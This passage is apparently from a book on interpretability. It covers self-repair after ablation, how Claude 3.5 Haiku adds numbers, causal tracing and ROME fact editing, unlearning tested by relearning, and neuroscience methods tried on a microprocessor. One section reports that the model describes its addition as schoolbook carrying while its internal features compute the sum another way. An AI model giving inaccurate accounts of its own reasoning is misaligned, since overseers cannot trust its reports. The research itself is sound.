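|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – |
| Main head | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Backup head | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 2.0 |

When the model runs normally, the main head supplies the whole logit difference. But a researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that the main head hardly matters and the backup doesn't matter at all, because the loss after removal measures only what the rest of the system can't replace.

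Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. On their sentences, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response caused the repair by removing the name movers and freezing the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did when only the name movers were removed. This is better evidence than the rise in the backups' contribution alone, because other changes in the model could have cancelled that rise.

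Gong and colleagues also proposed a way to find backups that nobody has documented. The method measures how much damage removing each head does, first in the intact model and then with the main heads missing, and ranks heads by the increase. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the main heads in particular and not to damage in general.

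The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests, the ranking agreed somewhat with a direct measure of how much each head repaired, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method chose made a circuit more complete than adding random heads did. In a stricter comparison, adding the chosen heads made the circuit more complete than adding the model's next most prominent induction heads in only five of the eight.

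### How self-repair works

Self-repair is not limited to artificial sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

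Some of this repair happens without any change in other heads or neurons. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 of this, and its removal increases the amplification by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

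Another mechanism involves components that counteract the head when the model runs normally. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined effect is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neuron has only stopped subtracting 0.7, but the result looks the same as if another component had replaced that much of the head's effect.

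Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one and that the opposition in the last example is typical. They point out that an ablation compares only two states, with and without the component, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on when something fails from a component that always responds in proportion to its input.

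Their solution was to change the strength of the signal gradually. In GPT-2 small they adjusted two of the name movers, using a dose λ that is 1 in normal running, 0 when the heads' activity no longer favours either name, and −1 when it favours the wrong name as strongly as it normally favours the right one. They then measured how much each later head contributed to the right answer, and compared the results with a straight line:

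contribution = a + γλ

A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line with a sudden rise, whereas a head that always counteracts the name movers would produce a steady slope with γ below zero.

Of the ten heads in the circuit that the change could reach, seven had contributions that varied linearly with λ, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a negative name mover, so that head's contribution rises by 0.89 when λ falls from 1 to 0, although nothing has switched on. The next steepest, −0.13, was for a backup name mover.

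These results make "backup" a misleading name for several of the heads. Rushing and Nanda had already noticed that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, and the backups in Gong's experiment contributed 0.57 while the model was still intact. But Ahmad and colleagues have not shown that one mechanism explains all self-repair. Their lines fit only between −1 and 1, and the intermediate doses they used as a check cannot rule out other smooth curves. Of the three remaining heads, two barely responded, and the third followed a straight line only after the researchers also controlled the head with the steepest slope.

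*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that self-repair involves more than one process. Ablating ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, led to self-repair of 0.97 logits. Heads that suppress copying contributed 0.32 logits by reducing their opposition, and changes in other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51. However, the 0.51 is a net total for many components, some of which may also have reduced their opposition.

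Components often oppose each other even in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between successive contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. At −0.2, if the two contributions are equally large, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

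In these models, removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the opposition to it. But this pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup name movers.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can often still tell which ones belong in a circuit. Self-repair is a bigger problem for identifying borderline components and for estimating how much a component contributes. Ablation can also overstate a component's importance when removing it disrupts later components that depended on its signal, as happened in the silenced finches.

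### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Wang and colleagues started with an analysis of the task and found heads that roughly fitted it. The obvious analysis of addition, however, turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises a study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers described the model's activity in terms of sparse features and traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced an answer.

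When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found two parallel pathways. One produced a rough total, with features that responded to numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computed only the last digit, with features that responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the pathways gave 95.

A rough total and a last digit are enough to determine the sum because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the rough total is 92 and the last digit is 5, the candidates include 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. This method always gives the right answer if the rough total is wrong by less than 5. It never requires carrying a 1 from one column to the next.

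The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not changed its method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, in whatever way helped it predict text.

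The model does not seem to add by the schoolbook method, although that method appears in the model's own explanation and is a correct analysis of the capacity to add. Anyone who can add single digits, carry and keep the columns in order can use it to add any two whole numbers. Finding the last digit resembles a schoolbook step, but the researchers found nothing that carried a 1. Someone who looked only for a component that carries would miss the two pathways, just as an engineer would find no multiplying part in a machine that multiplies by repeated addition.

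In the same study, the researchers experimented on the last-digit pathway. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active on some academic citations, including one for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as their account predicts, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output but a large effect through later features, as we would expect of an intermediate step.

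This experiment is better evidence for the role of one feature than for the account as a whole. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. A carrying step could exist in the part that the method doesn't capture. Still, the apparent carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B turned out to be false, which makes it less surprising that the researchers found no carrying step here.

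### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Other models also seem to do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several language models to a small share of their neurons. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. No single neuron could do a sum, but together they explained most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic.

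The errors of Llama 3 8B similarly suggest that it handles digits at least partly separately. When it compares two numbers below 1,000 that differ in only one digit, it makes mistakes on 6% of pairs that differ in the units, 3% that differ in the tens and 8% that differ in the hundreds. A system that represented numbers only as amounts should make the fewest mistakes on pairs that differ in the hundreds, because those numbers are furthest apart. The model's wrong answers to sums also tend to share most of their digits with the right answer, even when the two are far apart in value.

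Addition in such a model has identifiable parts, but they don't correspond to the sub-capacities a teacher would list. The rules also overlap, so when several support the answer 95, removing one may not change it.

### Components that serve several tasks

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements as well as in sums and citations. In one table, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at 6 minutes past the hour, so the model had to predict that it would end at 45 minutes past. The feature seems to do the same job in all these tasks, which is evidence for assigning a part to a sub-capacity that many tasks share, rather than assigning each task its own parts.

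A model can also use the same feature in different languages. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, they found the same core features for smallness and for opposites each time. Other features then put the answer into the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Haiku as in a smaller model.

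The same attention head can also serve different tasks. In 2024 Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick compared the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium with a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same. The model got 49.6% of the colour questions right, and the heads that steer attention away from wrong answers seemed to do too little. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave more as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because a head could appear in both circuits but do different jobs in each.

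Induction heads can have different functions in different tasks. Researchers first identified them as heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, they help the model predict "B". Wang and colleagues found that induction heads in the indirect-object circuit instead help signal where the repeated name first occurred.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method, and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and it used the copied circuits for both operations. This shows that training can build on an existing circuit, but not that such reuse would arise if researchers had not inserted a working circuit first.

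### Looking for a language network

In 2024 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for separation between capacities in 18 language models. They applied the localizer for the human language network, which compares responses to sentences with responses to made-up words. Ablating the units it selected severely impaired the models on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not.

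Removing random units is a useful control because it rules out the number of units lost as the sole cause of the harm. To establish selectivity, researchers would also have to show that other abilities survive. That is harder to test in a language model than in patients such as S.A. and P.R., who could judge events from drawings. A model that receives every problem as text may fail at reasoning only because it can no longer read the question. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localizers for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts, and found specialised units in some models but not others.

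In 2025, Michael Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead of units, using five models and ten tasks. Some tasks tested formal skills, such as grammar, and others tested functional ones, such as recalling facts or reasoning. The circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, which is consistent with a separate language network. But they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no sign of a single network that served all the formal tasks.

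Hanna and colleagues got a different result when they measured how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so they may have something in common that a count of shared components doesn't capture. Self-repair is one possible reason. If two sets of heads can do the same job, the circuits for two tasks could include different sets and still work in the same way.

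### Four findings to keep apart

In November 2026 Hu and colleagues proposed a set of principles for deciding what such experiments show. Four kinds of finding are easy to run together:

| Finding | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Researchers can read it from the model's activity | Whether the model uses it |
| Information is used | Changing it alters later activity or behaviour in the expected way | What computation it enters |
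| A part matters causally | Ablating or patching the part changes behaviour | What the part does |
| A part has a given role | Its effects match one account of its job better than the alternatives | How it works with other parts |

Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. In these experiments, how accurately researchers could read a property from a model's activity also poorly predicted how much that property affected the model's behaviour.

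The negative name movers illustrate the difference between showing that a component matters and identifying its role. Patching experiments showed that these heads lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Callum McDougall and colleagues later found that one of them lowers the score of whatever token the model is about to predict. The two ideas are compatible, but the second is more specific about what the head does. It also predicts, as researchers observed, that the head does less when they remove the name movers, because the model is then not as close to predicting "Mary".

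Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers trying to establish a component's role state the proposed operation in advance and predict where and when a change should have effects, and what it should not affect. The swap from 1995 to 1998 meets part of this standard, because the account predicted the new digit. A random disturbance might also have changed the year, but probably not to 1998.

None of the four findings shows that a component is the only one performing its role. Even a head with a well-supported role may share it with others, which researchers can discover only by removing or freezing parts in combination. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's method can stay fairly constant during training, and across models of different sizes, while the components that carry it out change. In such cases, a functional analysis may hold for a whole family of models, but researchers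 have to localize the components again in each one.

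## Whether locating a fact in a language model shows where to change it

Researchers often test a claim about what a component does by editing it. If one layer's weights store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing those weights should change the model's answer about where it is. Developers also want to use such edits to correct mistakes and remove private or dangerous information without retraining the model. But editing weights that had nothing to do with the fact can also change the answer.

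### Causal tracing and the first fact edits

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", and researchers record its activity at every layer and token.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
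3. They repeat the noisy run, but put back the recorded activity at one token and one layer. The amount by which the probability recovers is the tracing effect of that place.

For example, if the probability is 90% in the first run, 10% in the second and 50% in the third, restoring the activity recovered half of the loss.

The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the activity of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did, with peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points respectively.

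The restored activity might only identify the building for later layers, which then retrieve the city. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the MLPs frozen in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers then had little effect, so those layers depend on later MLPs to produce the answer. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them at the end of its name. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well.

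To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in an MLP as a memory in which Wk = v, where the pattern k stands for the subject and v for what the model recalls about it. ROME finds a new pattern v′ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

new W = W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

where u is a version of k adjusted for the patterns that are common in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives v′, as intended. A subject whose pattern overlaps little with u keeps nearly the same output as before.

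On a standard test, ROME changed 99.8% of the statements it was meant to change, but ordinary training of a single layer changed 99.6%. Meng and colleagues put more weight on CounterFact, a harder set of false statements. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left statements about similar subjects unchanged, while other methods did only one of these well. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle layers store facts.

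### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. But if tracing shows where a model stores each fact, it should predict which layer is best to edit for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit.

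Hase and colleagues used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raised the probability from 2% to 95%, for instance, would score 0.93/0.98, or about 95%. They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores they could explain:

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
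|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero.

Part of the reason may be that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little difference between facts for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning, which adjusted either one layer or five adjacent layers. They used all four methods on the original task and on four variants:

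| Task | Aim, for a university in Spain |
|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely even when noise hides the subject |

Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing success was strongest when the researchers used fine-tuning for fact forcing, the task most like causal tracing. Even then, they would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer. They got similar results with GPT-2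 XL, a second set of facts, and a localization method based on ablation.

An unstable measurement would also correlate poorly with edit success. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 with three different wordings of the prompt. If the traced layer varies this much for the same fact, it can't reliably show where the fact's weights are.

Tracing was still useful for broader choices. It drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. But tracing failed to show which layer to edit for a particular fact.

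### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model's activity carries information about a fact, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can control the answer. These places may differ because activity in one layer may carry information that an earlier layer's weights supplied.

An edit can also override a fact without removing it. Suppose the middle layers add 6 to the score for "Seattle", and an edit to a different layer adds 10 to the score for "Paris". The model will now answer "Paris", although the weights that favour "Seattle" have not changed. Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. But they acknowledge that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters.

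Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way for a change to succeed in a layer that normally plays no part. As a simplified example, suppose neuron A responds differently to the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model reads it. Neuron B does affect the answer, and negative values favour "Rome", but it is normally inactive for both buildings. A researcher takes the activity for the Colosseum and inserts it into a run about the Eiffel Tower:

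| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, after swapping both neurons | −1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, after swapping only the diagonal direction | 0 | −1 |

The diagonal direction gives equal weight to neurons A and B. Swapping activity along it turns a difference in A into a change in B, so the model answers "Rome". Swapping the full activity of both neurons doesn't change the answer, because B stays at zero. The false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B likewise came from joining two unrelated directions.

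Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind for real facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activity along them often changed the answer, but replacing the whole MLP's activity had a negligible effect. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to ROME's edits, and they expect such edits to exist in many MLP layers, whether or not those layers store the fact. Their result explains how an edit could succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, but it does not establish that every successful ROME edit in such a layer works this way.

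### Whether a successful edit is evidence of localization

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much researchers can learn about a location in a model from a successful edit there. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones. They had then made the model more truthful by pushing the activity of the 16 heads whose probes did this best towards the pattern for true answers.

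Wang and Veitch first repeated this experiment and found that the 16 chosen heads did much better than random sets of 16. This is weaker evidence that the chosen heads matter especially for truthfulness than it seems, because the researchers used the same activity both to choose the heads and to calculate the push. A head with a poor probe would also get a poor push, even if a better edit to that head could have worked.

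They therefore used training to find the best edit they could for any set of heads. The best edit to the 16 chosen heads was about as effective as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads, and the best edits to random sets were often just as good. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of these, editing that head alone was as effective as the unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

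Given this experiment, we can't safely infer from a successful edit that the edited heads are the only or even the main ones responsible for truthfulness. The experiment also doesn't show which heads contribute when the model runs normally, because a trained edit can add a new influence instead of adjusting an existing one. Wang and Veitch did find a slight advantage for the chosen heads when they measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote.

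A successful edit could still be evidence that a fact is stored where the edit was made, if equally well-trained edits failed everywhere else. Wang and Veitch's case shows that researchers have to make that comparison before drawing a conclusion.

### Better results from tracing and from studying mechanisms

Some recent experiments have found tracing more helpful. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers in the multimodal model Gemma 3. The traced layers scored higher on a fine-grained test of whether edits generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but lower on a fine-grained test of whether edits left other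 answers unchanged (17.4 against 19.8). The last three layers are also a weak comparison, because randomly chosen middle layers might have done as well as the traced ones.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Tracing identified early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, as it had in GPT-2 XL, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. But the layers matched only loosely, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by measuring how well edits worked. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chose layers using gradients, which estimate how small changes in a layer affect the output. This method improved overall editing scores by an average of 8.69% over random layers, and its results held up better over repeated edits than those of a tracing-like method. The choice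 of layer therefore matters, but tracing may not be the best way to make it.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger experimental evidence for using localization. It distinguishes layers that look up a fact during recall from later components that extract the answer. When a model processes an athlete's name, for example, the lookup layers add information about the athlete's sport, and later components turn this information into a word. The researchers found the lookup layers by training probes to predict the sport from each layer's output and choosing the layers where accuracy rose quickly.

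They then trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version they changed only the lookup layers. In others they changed the same number of weights, chosen by causal tracing or at random, or let any weight change.

All the edits used the same sentence format, so Guo and colleagues tested whether they carried over to multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to lookup layers did so to a meaningful degree, and their accuracy was more than 40% above that of the alternatives. The researchers also retrained the models on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the original answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

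After the edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers, as we would expect if those edits had overridden the facts without removing them. The probe result partly follows from the method, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers, but that choice doesn't explain the results on multiple-choice questions and relearning.

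The advantage also varied between tasks. When Guo and colleagues edited the sport associated with every athlete in one sport, most methods did about equally well. Relearning was uninformative on this task because a model retrained on half of the basketball players can answer "basketball" for the rest. It was also uninformative on CounterFact, because retraining did not bring back the original answers after any of the edits.

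These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changed the answer, not whether the original fact could return. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than unrestricted edits. Their results favour choosing where to edit by a location's role in recall rather than only by its effect on the output.

Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge without replacing it, has a similar problem. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of sets of weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights and mostly suppressed their effects while the model was running. Directly ablating the weights removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

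### Facts planted in known weights

Researchers do not know for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so when a targeted edit fails, they may have chosen the wrong target. They can avoid this uncertainty by planting new facts in weights they have selected. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about fictitious authors. When training on the facts to be removed later, they updated only a random 10% of certain MLP weights. They then tried to remove those facts by changing either the same weights or a different random 10%.

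Knowing the right location gave no clear advantage with any of four unlearning methods. With one method in Llama 3.1 8B, the score for balancing forgetting against keeping other knowledge was 0.619 when the method changed the right weights and 0.625 when it changed the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues then trained each layer's MLP output to match that of a model that had never learned the facts. The match was about as close when they changed the wrong weights as when they changed the right ones.

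In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the facts could come back. They planted private details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They measured precision as the probability that an unlearning method gives a higher score for change to a randomly chosen target weight than to a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. In their main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored 0.515. A method given the facts' locations scored 0.915.

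Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the removed facts by training the models on other people's details and then prompting them repeatedly. The models leaked the fewest email addresses when the facts had been removed with the method that used their location. For numerical details such as phone numbers, that method did no better than the best existing one.

This result may differ from Lee's because changes in many places can suppress a fact, but changes to the weights that store it are harder to undo. The evidence does not establish this. The method that used the known location also had a different training objective from the others, so location may not be the only reason it succeeded. Both experiments confined facts more tightly than ordinary training is likely to.

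How an edit changes the weights matters, as well as which weights it changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that unlearning is easiest to reverse when it acts along the directions in which a model's activity varies most. An edit could therefore resist relearning because it acted along directions in which activity varies less, even if it missed the weights that originally stored the fact.

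Unlearning also does less damage when a model keeps different kinds of knowledge apart. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, two unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most separated models as in the least separated one. With a third method, the advantage was only 1.3-fold. None of the methods was given the location of the biology knowledge, so separation can help even when researchers do not target a location. The training that created the separation may also have changed other properties of the models.

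### What a fair test would require

Suppose researchers claim that certain weights store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and editing those weights makes the model say "Rome". They need to compare this edit with the same kind of edit at many other locations, using the same number of weights and the same amount of training. If the other edits work as well, the original edit's success is no evidence that the fact is stored in the chosen weights. The researchers also need to repeat the comparison for individual facts, because a layer where edits work well on average may not be where the model stores a particular fact.

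They should then test related facts. An edited model should give the new answer to paraphrases and infer what follows from it, such as which country a visitor to the tower would be in, while still placing the Louvre in Paris. ROME's edits often fail such tests. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that the edits did much worse when a question used a synonym or reversed the relation. For example, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". Failing the reversed question is weaker evidence against the location than failing a paraphrase, because a model may store the two directions separately.

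Finally, researchers should try to bring the original facts back by retraining the model on some of them and testing it on the others. The facts must be independent, so that the model cannot infer the second group from the first. The control edits should cause the same amount of forgetting and the same damage to general performance, and act along similarly prominent directions. Otherwise an edit might last longer only because it was larger or did more harm.

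If relearning easily restores the original fact after every control edit but not after the edit to the chosen weights, that is good evidence that those weights helped store it. If neighbouring facts also survive the edit to the chosen weights, the evidence supports the claim that the edit was selective. Showing that the fact was stored only in those weights would also require searching the rest of the model for copies, using probes and different kinds of prompt, because relearning may fail to revive a copy that still exists.

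## Tests on systems whose workings can be checked

Researchers usually have no correct answer against which to check a localization method's results on brains and ordinary models. They can instead test the method on a system whose design they know. For example, they can plant a fact in weights they have chosen and check whether the method finds those weights. They can also use a system so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation, and then count how many pass the usual tests.

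### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, then decodes it and carries it out. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors, or electronic switches, connect. The simulation shows the state of every transistor at every moment.

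Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| One game fails to start | 186 |
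| All three games start | about 1,565 |

A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are for Donkey Kong and others are for Space Invaders. Together, such results would form a double dissociation, but the chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that these transistors perform general operations that one program happens to use and another does not.

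If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that subtracts before drawing its first frame, disabling a transistor in the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong, even though the transistor does the same job in every program that subtracts. The transistor contributes to the game by serving a sub-capacity, subtraction. The test could also miss contributions, because a transistor that a game needs only after the first frame would appear to have no effect.

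Recording from the chip was also misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they examined was directly related to brightness, and they suggest the pattern came from differences between stages of the game. Average activity in different patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.

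Other methods gave some correct results. In one, researchers infer that region A influences region B if A's past activity helps to predict B's. This method correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. An engineer would also want to know which parts decode instructions and which do arithmetic, but none of the methods showed this.

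### Whether transistors and games were a fair test

Critics can object that single transistors are the wrong parts to test and games are the wrong tasks, because an adder contains many transistors and starting a game involves many operations. Jonas and Kording accept much of this. They say disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation, and that disabling something larger, such as the console's whole graphics chip, might have revealed a broad division of labour.

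*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* applies Saul Sternberg's distinction between processors and the processes they implement to the experiment. Donkey Kong is a process that the chip implements. Its sub-capacities, such as moving a barrel down a ramp, appear in the program, but the chip performs all of them with the same general-purpose circuits. Looking for a transistor that moves barrels is therefore as misguided as looking for the part of a person that multiplies 2 by 7.

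The critics know which parts and tasks to choose because they know the design. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster describes how an investigator might work upwards from the smallest parts. The investigator could discover simple logical operations by controlling one transistor and then a handful, and then work out what a small circuit such as an adder does. But Benster points out that nobody knows what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy.

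An investigator without the design could still have discovered that "Donkey Kong transistor" was the wrong label by testing more games. Suppose that a third of all games use a certain operation before their first frame, and that whether one game uses it tells us nothing about the others. The probability that exactly one game in a sample uses it is

3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 44% for three games

20 × (1/3) × (2/3)¹⁹ ≈ 0.3% for twenty games

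With three games, a transistor needed for this operation would often seem specific to one of them. With twenty, it almost never would.

Testing more games would show that the transistor had been mislabeled, but not what it does. To show that a transistor belongs to an adder, the investigator would need to write short programs that differ in one operation and predict which sums the damaged chip gets wrong. Jonas and Kording say that such programs may be possible for the chip, but neuroscientists cannot make a brain perform one operation at a time.

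Damage to a brain may also be more informative than damage to a chip. Benster notes that computers tend either to run or to crash, while brain damage more often changes behaviour subtly. When Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed neurons in an area of the young zebrafish brain thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often. Researchers can learn very little from a blank screen, but a change like this at least suggests what the area might do.

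### Listing every explanation of a small network

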